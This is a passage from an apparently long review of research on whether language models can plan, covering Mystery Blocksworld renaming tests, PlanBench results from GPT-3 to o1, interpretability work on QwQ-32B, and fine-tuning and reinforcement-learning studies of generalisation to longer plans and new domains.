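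Length caused trouble even at instance sizes seen in training. The Blocksworld model trained on random walks reached 75% of its goals with written-out states and 97% without them. More training data largely solved this problem, raising the average for models with written-out states to 97%.

Ordinary plans have the same problem to a lesser degree, since larger instances usually both have longer descriptions and need more actions. Sarrof and colleagues avoided it by first adding objects while keeping plans at 100 actions, then lengthening the plans with the number of objects fixed. A similar test for writing plans could use ten-block instances that need only two actions, alongside small instances that need many.

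Another option is to keep the model's input short. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the error rate per step rises towards that of random guessing as irrelevant text accumulates, but stays constant if the input contains only what is needed for the current step. The proof concerns plans of unlimited length, so it doesn't show how much the extra text would raise the error rate in a plan of sixty steps.

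Their own system stores its working notes outside the model and feeds them back one piece at a time. With it, small transformers solved more than 99% of new Blocksworld problems. But the training data included problems of every size in the test, so this wasn't a test of larger instances. The data also spelled out the simplest Blocksworld routine, unstacking everything first, so the model could copy a method instead of discovering one.

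## Mystery Blocksworld: the same problems under other names

Unlike the previous section's tests, which used larger instances with familiar names, Mystery Blocksworld keeps the instances small and changes only the names. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Drew McDermott put renamed domains into the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners worked on any domain. A classical planner passes this check automatically because it never uses the meaning of a name.

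### How the renaming works

PlanBench contains two renamed versions of Blocksworld. The deceptive version replaces the names with ordinary English words unrelated to blocks, and the random version replaces them with strings of letters and digits. Valmeekam and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's success depends on the rules in the prompt or on everyday knowledge associated with words like "pickup" and "on-table".

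In the deceptive version, "clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "hand empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "A is on B" becomes "A craves B". The blocks are called "object a", "object b" and so on. The three-block instance from the first section starts with A craves B, planet B, planet C, province A, province C and harmony. The goal is that C craves B and A craves C. The table translates the six-action plan.

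| Step | Original plan | Renamed plan | Facts the action needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack A B | feast A from B | A craves B, province A, harmony |
| 2 | put-down A | succumb A | pain A |
| 3 | pick-up C | attack C | province C, planet C, harmony |
| 4 | stack C B | overcome C from B | pain C, province B |
| 5 | pick-up A | attack A | province A, planet A, harmony |
| 6 | stack A C | overcome A from C | pain A, province C |

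Each action's preconditions still hold when it is taken. For example, feasting A from B makes "pain A" true, and succumbing A then restores harmony. The plan is the same, though most readers will find it harder to follow.

The original and deceptive English prompts differ in format as well as names. The original prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, for example that a block is clear if no other block is on top of it. The deceptive prompt lists, for each action, the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts that change. A lower score on the deceptive prompt could therefore come partly from its format. PlanBench problems written in PDDL avoid this problem because the rules have the same format whatever the names are.

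### From GPT-3 to o1

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave five OpenAI models the same 600 instances of three to five blocks under all three sets of names. Each prompt was in English and contained one solved example. The table gives the number of instances each model solved.

| Model | Original names | Deceptive words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 14 | 5 |
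| InstructGPT-3.5 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |

Only GPT-4 solved enough of the original problems for renaming to lower its score much. Its success rate fell from 34.3% to 4.3% with deceptive words and 2% with random strings. Without an example, it solved 210 original instances, one deceptive instance and no random ones. GPT-3.5's zeros are a different kind of failure, because it usually answered that the problem had no solution.

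The change of format can't explain GPT-4's drop in performance. On PDDL prompts without an example, it solved 106 of the original instances and 3 of the deceptive ones. With one example, it solved 75 original instances and 17 deceptive ones.

GPT-4's plans for the renamed problems were also hard to repair. The researchers took 50 failed instances from each version and sent GPT-4 the validator's error messages for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of the original instances but only 5 of the deceptive ones. They also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a flawed plan and fixes it. On the original problems, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one. On the deceptive problems, GPT-4's plans did not help LPG, which averaged 16.1 steps with them and 15.8 from an empty plan.

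The first large improvement came in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week of its release. The table gives the percentage of 600 instances solved without an example in the prompt. LLaMA 3.1 405B was the best of the non-reasoning models on problems with the original names.

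| Model | Original names | Deceptive words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.7 | 0.8 | not reported |
| o1-mini | 56.7 | 19.2 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

No ordinary model reached 5% on the deceptive version, with or without an example. The researchers also tested o1-preview with new random strings as names, in case the deceptive words were in its training data. They changed the prompt format at the same time, so the drop from 52.8% with deceptive words to 37.3% with random strings may not be due to the names alone.

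Renaming also slowed o1-preview down. It took about 40 seconds per instance with the original names, 83 with deceptive words and 111 with random strings, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second in every case. In a one-example version of the random-string test, o1-preview wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable instances impossible, which it never did with the original names.

Larger problems were at least as hard for o1-preview as renamed ones. It solved 23.6% of 110 instances that kept the original names but had 6 to 20 blocks and required plans of at least 20 actions.

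*A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam et al., 2025) extended the o1 evaluation to DeepSeek R1, and later reasoning models have done much better. Wizwand's *Planning on Mystery Blocksworld*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists April 2026 results of 83.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 81% for o4-mini, 79.7% for an updated DeepSeek R1, and 10.3% for DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model. The page doesn't give the number of problems, so these scores are only a rough guide, and newer models have since replaced all four. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) applied the renaming test to harder competition domains.

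### The argument that models retrieve plans

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and their colleagues concluded from the 2023 results that GPT-4 was not planning when it solved Blocksworld problems. They argued that reasoning from the rules would give the same plan whatever names the problem used, but GPT-4's success depended heavily on the names, so it can't have been reasoning that way. They thought it instead matched the problem to familiar patterns in its training text and produced a plan that resembled them. They later called this process "approximate retrieval".

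Two other observations fit this view. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 was not reliably better at instances with short plans, although a search would normally find short plans more easily. They also found that InstructGPT-3 failed many instances it had previously solved when they put a different example in the prompt.

The argument doesn't extend to every language model. By 2024, the same group described o1 as an "approximate reasoner", partly because it could solve many of the renamed problems.

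The argument's weak point is its assumption that names don't affect reasoning. This is true of a classical planner, which applies the rules without mistakes, but a system that reasons imperfectly may make more mistakes when the words are unfamiliar or distracting. GPT-4's drop in performance shows that it relied on the names, but it could have relied on them in several ways.

A test with a translation key makes the simple retrieval account harder to accept. Valmeekam and colleagues added a dictionary to the deceptive prompt, explaining, for example, that "province object a" means that block A is clear. They also suggested that the model work in terms of blocks and translate the plan back. GPT-4 solved 10% of the instances, compared with about 35% under the original names. If it had simply retrieved plans for familiar problems, the dictionary should have made those plans available again. The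 result suggests, as the researchers concluded, that GPT-4 couldn't combine translation with planning. In a 2023 renaming test by Pallagani and colleagues, CodeT5 didn't have to translate, because a program swapped the new object names for familiar ones before the model read the problem. Its success rate returned almost exactly to its ordinary level.

### Other explanations for the fall

The original names contain useful information that the PDDL rules never state. Anyone who reads "stack" and "on" knows that a block can't sit on two others at once. Without those names, a reader would have to work this out from the effects of the four actions. A model that uses such knowledge relies on the names but may still be planning.

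The deceptive words could also mislead. "Attack" and "pain" suggest violence, and they set off Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter, which blocked its answers. But GPT-4 and o1-preview both did worse on random strings than on deceptive words, which suggests that misleading meanings were not the main problem.

Random strings are also hard to copy exactly. In the o1-preview test, the stack action was called j4gv801gnu2it0yj. A language model receives such a string as many short tokens and has to reproduce it exactly, along with eight others like it. One wrong character makes the action invalid even if the plan is right.

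Unfamiliar names may also add work, for people as well as models. Valmeekam and colleagues found that 39 of 50 people could solve an ordinary Blocksworld instance, but they didn't test anyone on the renamed versions. People would presumably be slower and make more mistakes on those, but nobody would conclude from this that they couldn't plan.

GPT-4's results are weak evidence that workload mattered, since writing out the state before and after every action seems to have helped it more where the names gave no help. When the researchers had it do this, its score on the original problems hardly changed (206 to 214), but its score on the deceptive ones doubled from 26 to 54. The researchers didn't consider this a significant improvement, and 9% is still very low.

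A cleaner experiment would keep the instances and prompt format the same and use four new sets of names, renaming the predicates in the same way as the actions.

| New names for the actions | Useful meaning? | Misleading meaning? | Hard to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, such as "grab" for pick-up | Yes | No | No |
| Single letters | No | No | No |
| Long random strings | No | No | Yes |
| Original names swapped, such as "unstack" for stack | No | Yes | No |

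Comparing performance with synonyms and with single letters would show how much meaningful names help. Comparing single letters with long strings would show how much copying long names hurts performance, and comparing single letters with swapped names would show how much misleading words hurt it. Giving the same problems to people, with a time limit, would show how much of each effect is specific to language models.

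Even this wouldn't show whether a model relies on retrieval or on sensible use of the names, since performance should fall in either case when the names lose their meaning. A better test is to keep the names and change a rule, for instance by limiting the room on the table, as Gupta and Nau do.

### Twenty sets of names for one reasoning model

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) made some of these comparisons for a single model in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, on four-block problems. They used 15 sets of names in their main experiments, including PlanBench's deceptive words, and added five more to test their explanation of the results. With the original names, QwQ solved 96% of the problems. The table shows half of the other sets.

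| Names for pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7 |
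| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5 |

Scores on Mystery Blocksworld vary greatly with the names the experimenter chooses, even though the underlying problems are identical. A single set of names is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles renaming.

Misleading names can clearly make the problems harder. The names "release, grasp, separate, combine" mean nearly the opposite of what the actions do, and QwQ solved 7% of the problems with these names but 29% with invented words. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that names are hardest to ignore when they make sense together, as words about gardening or a court case do. This fits several of the low scores but not the 27% for cooking words, which is slightly above the median of 25% for all twenty sets.

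The random strings gave the best result because QwQ recognised the problems as Blocksworld and translated the names back. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, while successful solutions under the other names typically took 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers think that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in its training data, but a model could also recognise the domain from its distinctive rules, which the strings don't disguise. Either way, the high score shows that the problem becomes much easier once a model recognises the domain. QwQ did less than half as well with the invented words, which also had no meaning.

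QwQ may have failed some problems only because it reached the token limit before finishing. The researchers set the limit at 24,576 tokens, not far above the length of a typical successful solution, so a higher limit might have raised the scores for the harder names.

Factors other than reasoning training also helped. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 18% of the problems that used PlanBench's deceptive words. Two smaller models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning solved only 8% and 10%.

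### How the names change inside the model

Kharlapenko and colleagues then looked at what happens inside QwQ as it works. They recorded its activations wherever an action's name appeared in its reasoning and averaged them over many problems. This gave a vector, or list of numbers, for each action at each stage. From each vector they subtracted the average for all four actions, which left what was distinctive about that action. Written out, the vector for action a is

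r̃ₐ = rₐ − ¼(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄).

QwQ's internal vectors for "attack" and "illuminate", which both mean pick-up, were not very similar at first. Their similarity grew as the reasoning went on and levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, around the time QwQ usually stopped examining single actions and started to combine them. The vectors also became more like those from problems with the original names, while vectors for different actions moved apart. This suggests that QwQ's representation of an action depends on more than the English word used for it.

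The same thing happened when the researchers fed QwQ's written reasoning to the base model QwQ was trained from. Reasoning training therefore probably taught the model to write enough to use an ability the base model already had.

Similar vectors don't prove that the model uses them. "Attack" and "illuminate" appear in similar places in the reasoning, next to the same kinds of facts, and that alone could make their activations similar. The researchers tested this by changing the activations:

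1. They collected vectors for each action and predicate from a late stage of 40 problems that QwQ had solved.
2. They went back to an early stage of QwQ's reasoning on 100 other problems, between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens in.
3. Wherever a name appeared, they replaced the activation h with ⅔h + ⅓v, where v is the late-stage vector, and rescaled the result to its original length.
4. They let QwQ finish and counted the valid plans.

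With PlanBench's deceptive words, the success rate rose from 33% to as much as 44%, but that figure is for the best of four layers and one of the most responsive sets of names. Averaged over 14 sets, the statistically significant gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. This is fairly weak evidence, because the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05 in one-sided tests and the researchers tried several layers and kinds of vector.

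Vectors averaged over all the sets of names worked slightly better than vectors from the same set. This suggests that the useful part is a meaning shared by an action's different names, such as "takes a clear block off the table". But random noise in the early layers also raised the success rate, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings of the words. And in a smaller test on later layers, swapping the actions' vectors helped about as much as using the right ones.

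Subtracting the late-stage vectors lowered the success rate by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched vectors did. In another test, the researchers replaced the activations for every name with the averaged vectors. QwQ did better when each action got its own vector than when the vectors were shuffled. But it still solved a reasonable share of the problems when all the actions got the same vector, so it must have recovered much of the information from the rest of the text.

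Together, the interventions make it likely that these changes help QwQ to plan, though they account for little of the gap between 33% and 96%. The changes are also evidence against the idea that QwQ just retrieves plans associated with the words in the prompt, since its representation of "attack" comes to reflect the rules for that action. QwQ might still use a subtler form of retrieval, matching each name to a familiar action and then recalling a familiar kind of plan.

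### Renaming a quarter of the names at a time

PlanBench either keeps all the names or replaces them all. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaces them in stages. It distinguishes structural complexity, which it measures by the length of the shortest plan, from semantic interpretability, which is how easily a model can make sense of the names.

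The researchers could easily estimate structural complexity without reading the names. They used a heuristic of the kind described in the first section, which assumes that actions never make anything false. Its ranking of instances by difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match) with the true plan lengths across Blocksworld, Logistics and a renamed Blocksworld.

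One experiment tested the effect of names on 40 Blocksworld instances that a simple search could solve. It replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model without special reasoning training, received the full PDDL files and no examples. A program checked each plan.

| Names replaced | Solved, out of 40 | Success rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
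|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5 | 52.0–79.9 |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5 | 47.0–75.8 |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5 | 32.9–62.5 |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5 | 24.2–53.0 |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0 | 26.3–55.4 |

Every row uses the same 40 instances, so their shortest plans can't have changed and the fall of 27.5 points must come from the names. Forty instances are enough to make the overall fall credible, but too few to trust the differences between neighbouring rows. It is therefore too early to say whether performance falls a little with each lost name or starts to fall only when the domain is no longer recognisable.

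Qwen kept more than half of its success under complete renaming, while GPT-4 kept about a tenth or less in 2023. Differences in the test instances may explain part of this gap. Debnath and colleagues chose theirs from a set whose shortest plans typically had four actions, and many PlanBench instances need longer plans.

A second test by the same team shows why the renamed problems should be the same instances as the ordinary ones. On separately generated sets of 40 problems, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of the renamed ones, so renaming appeared to do no harm. A smaller Qwen model fell from 40% to zero, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 40% to 27.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this pattern. Differences between the sets could account for some of it, since Qwen 2.5-72B's score on ordinary Blocksworld was less than half its score in the main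 test.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole fall in the main test to semantic interpretability. This goes a little too far, because meaningless names are also harder to copy. Qwen never refused to answer, and the researchers report that the additional failures were malformed actions and actions with false preconditions. A malformed action may be just a spelling mistake in an otherwise correct plan, whereas a false precondition suggests that the model lost track of the state. Separate counts of the two would show how much of the fall was a failure to understand the problem.

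## Written reasoning and reward training outside the training set

Most of the models in these experiments learned from finished plans, which don't explain why each action is legal or how it helps reach the goal. Since 2024, several teams have tried to teach models more than this, some with written reasoning and others with reinforcement learning. Not all of them tested their models on problems that clearly differ from the training data.

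### Worked reasoning in the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting adds written reasoning to the solved examples in a prompt, in the hope that the model will copy the method. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on a very easy kind of Blocksworld problem, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. The solver only has to find the bottom block and stack the others in order, so a tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions. The examples for these problems showed towers of two or three blocks, and the test towers had three to twenty.

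The team compared several kinds of reasoning. One states the facts before and after each action and explains why the action is legal, which would work in any domain. Another shows how to unstack everything and rebuild, which solves any Blocksworld problem. The narrowest only shows how to build a tower from blocks on the table. The results table gives the percentage of 261 tower problems solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
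|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| General examples, no reasoning | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| General examples, each action checked | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| General examples, unstack-and-rebuild routine | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Tower examples, no reasoning | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Tower examples, stacking routine | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues found that success fell steeply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, whichever prompt they used. A model that had learned the stacking procedure should build a tower of twenty blocks almost as reliably as a tower of three. The researchers conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn the procedure.

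Their figures don't support their further claim that only the narrowest prompt kept most of the benefit. The general routine did nearly as well as the narrowest prompt for both GPT-4 models and better for Claude. Prompts helped when they showed how to choose the next action. Explaining why each action was legal made little difference to the GPT-4 models and seems to have hurt Claude.

The models did generalise to some taller towers. Blocks A, B and C allow only six different three-block tower problems, but GPT-4 solved about 155 problems with the stacking prompt. Unless the test set repeats the small problems many times, most of its successes were on towers taller than any in the examples.

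The paper also tests whether compounding error explains such failures. Five models correctly answered all 118 possible one-step sums in a simple arithmetic task, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made of those steps. The researchers infer that accumulating errors can't be the cause. But the test only rules out errors on isolated steps. As in Sinha and colleagues' running totals, accuracy on each step may have fallen as the text grew longer. On a simpler task, tracking whether a coin is heads up, success stayed above 90% for up to 30 steps.

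In the same year, Bohnet and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about examples in the prompt, but their results conflict less with those of Stechly and colleagues than the conclusions do. The conclusions differ largely because Bohnet and colleagues asked whether more or better-chosen examples raise the success rate, while Stechly and colleagues asked whether a model learns a procedure that works at any size. Bohnet and colleagues also tested a smaller increase in size, from examples with 3–7 blocks to problems with 8–9, and reported one average for each range, which hides any decline within it. When they tested a fine-tuned model on 8–20 blocks, its success also fell steadily with size.

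### Training on reasoning in eight domains

A prompt can hold only a few pieces of worked reasoning, but fine-tuning can use thousands. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model, on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics. Each training text gives the rules, the problem and the plan in English, and every plan has 3–16 actions. The team then tested the model on four sets, with 200 problems per domain:

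- new problems from the same domains, with plans of familiar length
- problems from the same domains that need 17–32 actions
- problems from two new domains, Tower of Hanoi and Storage
- Blocksworld and Logistics with misleading names, as in Mystery Blocksworld.

The first set is in-distribution, and the other three are out-of-distribution for a model trained only on the 3–16 action plans.

Huang and colleagues scored validity and executability separately, so a plan whose actions are all legal gets some credit even if it doesn't reach the goal. They counted a plan as executable only if it had more than three actions, because an empty plan contains no illegal action. The executability score partly addresses the criticism in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* that success rates ignore the quality of failed plans.

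They tried five additions to ordinary fine-tuning. Shuffling reorders the sentences that describe the rules and the problem, so that the model can't rely on their position. State reasoning writes out an action's preconditions before it and its effects after it. Goal reasoning repeats the goal before each action and estimates how many steps remain. Self-correction inserts wrong actions into the training plans, each followed by a marker that cancels it. The fifth addition was reinforcement learning. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of valid plans, then the percentage of executable ones.

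| Training | Familiar length | Longer plans | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and plans only | 99.3 / 99.8 | 34.8 / 42.3 | 0 / 20.1 |
| With shuffling | 99.5 / 99.8 | 35.0 / 48.3 | 0 / 75.5 |
| With shuffling and state reasoning | 98.9 / 99.5 | 29.5 / 43.0 | 0 / 100 |
| With shuffling and goal reasoning | 96.8 / 98.5 | 12.1 / 18.7 | 5.5 / 53.4 |
| With shuffling and self-correction | 99.7 / 99.9 | 32.6 / 50.6 | 0 / 70.9 |
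| With reinforcement learning | 99.2 / 99.6 | 41.5 / 51.3 | 12.5 / 23.0 |

On the renamed problems, every version scored zero on both measures.

Ordinary fine-tuning worked almost perfectly at plan lengths seen in training but much less well on longer plans, where validity ranged from 13.5% in Blocksworld to 66% in Childsnack. In Childsnack, the order in which children get their sandwiches doesn't matter, and the model's main mistake was leaving some children out. Gemini made a similar mistake in Logistics, with legal plans that left packages undelivered.

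The score of zero on renamed problems is odd, because these problems follow the same rules as two of the training domains. The model often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains. Ordinary names may have helped it work out which actions belonged in the new domains, whereas the misleading names gave it no such help.

### Why an executable plan may not be valid

In the table, every plan written with state reasoning in the new domains was executable, but none reached the goal. For example, in the three-block Blocksworld instance from the first section, a model could write "unstack A B, stack A B, unstack A B, stack A B". All four actions are legal, but the blocks end up where they started.

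State reasoning helps the model avoid illegal actions but not choose between legal ones. Emami and colleagues' fine-tuned models showed the same gap. Stechly and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since prompting the model to check each action hardly helped, but giving it a routine for choosing actions helped a lot.

On longer plans, goal reasoning cut validity to about a third of its level with shuffling alone, although it should have helped with that choice. The model tended to estimate step counts within the range it had seen in training. If it starts a 25-action problem by estimating 14 remaining steps, it will probably stop too soon or lose track of the plan. Huang and colleagues say that goal reasoning did not improve results outside the training distribution, but their table shows that 5.5% of its plans in the new domains were valid, while most other versions produced no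 valid plans there. This may not mean much, because no plans were valid when they combined goal reasoning with another kind of training.

Another test suggests that plan length caused part of the difficulty. The team gave the model the first 15 correct actions of each long plan, so that the remainder was of roughly familiar length. The score of the version with both state and goal reasoning rose from 23.8%, the lowest of the versions compared, to 54.2%, the highest. This was still far below its 98.7% on ordinary problems of familiar length, perhaps because it had to work out the state after the 15 actions.

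Self-correction didn't increase the share of valid plans, although in a separate test the model flagged 98.1% of wrong actions and 87.5% of its flags were right. A model can recognise a wrong action without being able to find the right one. The wrong actions in the training data also all came from later in the correct plan, so the model may have had little training on other kinds of mistake.

### A reward for part of a plan

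Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each plan the model writes. The obvious choice is 1 for a valid plan and 0 for any other, but a model that nearly always fails would then get almost nothing but zeros and have little to learn from. Huang and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the longest contiguous common subsequence, which is the longest unbroken run of actions that the model's plan shares with a reference plan. If P is the model's plan and P_ref the reference plan, the reward is

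R = 1 if P is valid, and otherwise |longest shared run| / |P_ref|.

The reference plan for the three-block instance is unstack A B, put-down A, pick-up C, stack C B, pick-up A, stack A C. The table shows the reward for three other plans.

| Model's plan | What happens | Longest shared run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up C, stack C B, pick-up A, stack A C | Illegal at step 2, because A is on B | 4 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
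| unstack A B, put-down A, pick-up C, stack C B | Legal, but A stays on the table | 4 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| unstack A B, stack A C, unstack A C, put-down A, pick-up C, stack C B, pick-up A, stack A C | Valid, with a detour | 5 | 1 |

The reward is the same for the first two plans, although one fails almost immediately and the other is legal but half finished, so it doesn't reward executability as such. But a valid plan always gets the full reward, no matter how little it resembles the reference plan. That was not true of Pallagani and colleagues' plan generalisation error.

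Reinforcement learning raised validity on longer plans from 34.8% to 41.5%. The model trained on a tenth of the long problems and was tested on the rest, so plans of 17–32 actions were no longer outside its training distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tenth reached 37.7%. Seeing longer problems could therefore account for about 2.9 points of the 6.7-point gain, and the method for the other 3.8.

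Tower of Hanoi and Storage did remain unseen, and validity on these two domains rose from zero to 12.5%, about 50 of 400 problems. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of general planning strategies, but the figure is an average over both domains, so all the successes could have come from one. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Huang and colleagues emphasise the gains on longer problems and make no claim about new domains.

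### Training with a validator's corrections

In the state reasoning above, no program checks what the model writes. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, used the validator VAL to check the reasoning during training. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, first trains a model on correct and deliberately wrong plans, with explanations of why each action is legal or illegal. A second phase then repeats these steps up to 10 or 15 times:

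1. The model writes a plan, with the preconditions of each action and the state before and after it.
2. VAL checks every step and the whole plan.
3. One update to the weights penalises mistakes in single steps.
4. Another update penalises plans that don't work.

The main part of the penalty for a step compares the state s that the model wrote with the true state s*:

d(s, s*) = |s \ s*| + |s* \ s|.

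Here d is the number of false facts the model included plus the number of true facts it left out. After "unstack A B" in the three-block instance, the hand holds A and B is clear. If the model lists the hand as empty and omits the fact that B is clear, but gets everything else right, then d = 2.

VAL's feedback indicates whether an action is valid and, in the more detailed version, which precondition failed. At test time the model gets no feedback. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that Llama-3-8B solved in each domain, with up to 15 rounds in the second phase.

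| Training | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 11 | 1 |
| First phase only | 78 | 23 | 32 |
| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72 | 45 | 17 |
| Both phases, valid-or-invalid feedback | 89 | 72 | 49 |
| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94 | 79 | 64 |

Both phases clearly helped, and detailed feedback seems to have helped most where the names were misleading. The paper reports similar results for GPT-4 (91%, 78% and 59%), but these are harder to interpret because it is unclear how the team could have updated that model's weights in the same way. OpenAI has not released the weights, and the paper lists two consumer graphics cards as its hardware.

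It is also unclear whether any of these tests was out-of-distribution. Verma and colleagues describe the test domains and problems as new and unseen, but they don't say which domains or problem sizes they trained on. All the training prompts they print come from Blocksworld. The Blocksworld score is therefore best read as a result on unseen instances, which may have been no larger than those in training.

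How to interpret the scores in the other two domains depends on whether the training data included those domains, which is the missing detail. A score of 64% on Mystery Blocksworld would be remarkable for an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary Blocksworld, since every version of Huang and colleagues' model scored zero on renamed problems. If the training data included Mystery Blocksworld, the model had just learned those names. The paper's section on generalisation across domains doesn't settle this, because it compares scores in the three domains without holding one out of training.

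The training material contains at least one error. An explanation of a wrong plan suggests a correction that stacks A on B and then picks up B, which is illegal because A is on top of B. VAL would have caught this, but the explanation is from the first phase of training, before VAL's feedback is used.

### Rewards for everyday planning problems

Reinforcement learning can also use problems that have no PDDL description. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated problems of more than 30 types, such as exam timetables, nurse rosters and delivery routes. Each problem has a checklist of requirements, and a plan passes only if it meets all of them. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of these problems and tested it on two existing travel-planning benchmarks.

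The share of plans that met every requirement rose from 28.9% to 46.9% on TravelPlanner and from 50.9% to 58.4% on ChinaTravel. Training on a similar number of problems that people wrote from scratch raised these shares much less, to 33.9% and 52.4%. The trained model also improved on three tests of following complicated instructions, from an average of 38.7% to 45.8%. Training on generated problems that less often had a clear best answer raised this average by less than one point. The researchers think that when many mediocre plans can earn the reward, a model learns to satisfy separate requirements without fitting them together.

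These benchmarks were new to the training process, but the 30 types of training task include travel itineraries, such as three-day trips. The result shows that training carried over to travel problems written by other people, with different wording and requirements. It doesn't show transfer to an unseen kind of planning, which could be tested by leaving all routing and travel problems out of the training data. The gains in following instructions do suggest that some of the benefit extends beyond travel.

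PlanningBench's scores also depend on a language model that judges each answer against the checklist. Katz and colleagues list unreliable validation as a common fault in research on planning with language models. For problems written in PDDL, VAL can supply the reward instead, as it did in a ten-domain experiment in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*.

### Harder tasks and new environments

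In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested generalisation to harder tasks and to new environments separately. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments: shopping on a website (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), doing household tasks (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI). The model takes one action at a time and receives the result before choosing the next, so it can recover from a mistake that would ruin a plan written in one pass.

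Within each environment, the team rated tasks easy or hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at them. The table gives that model's average percentage score on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
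| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Averaged over the five environments, training on easy tasks brought nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that training on hard ones did. Scores were 2 to 10 points lower than with training on hard tasks, whereas Gemini's fell by about 53 points when it went from small to large Logistics instances. The two shifts aren't equivalent, because a hard task here is one that the model often failed, and it need not involve more objects or steps than an easy one. Much of the training may also have taught the model how each environment works, which helps with easy and hard tasks alike.

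Training in one environment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score there by an average of 41 points, but raised its scores in the other four environments by an average of only 3.4. The smaller model gained an average of 3.3 points in new environments.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, probably because both environments require good search queries. Training on BabyAI instead lowered it to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

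Training the model in a second environment worked much better than relying on transfer. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score hardly changed (86.5% to 86.3%). Adding environments one by one is a practical way to cover more of them, but they are no longer unseen once the model has trained on them.

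## Models trained on several domains and tested on new ones

Training in one environment helped Xi and colleagues' model little in the other four. Training on many domains might work better, because no single routine fits them all, so the model is more likely to learn to use the rules in the prompt. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues tried this in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, training on ten domains and testing on two new ones.

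### Ten domains in training, two held out

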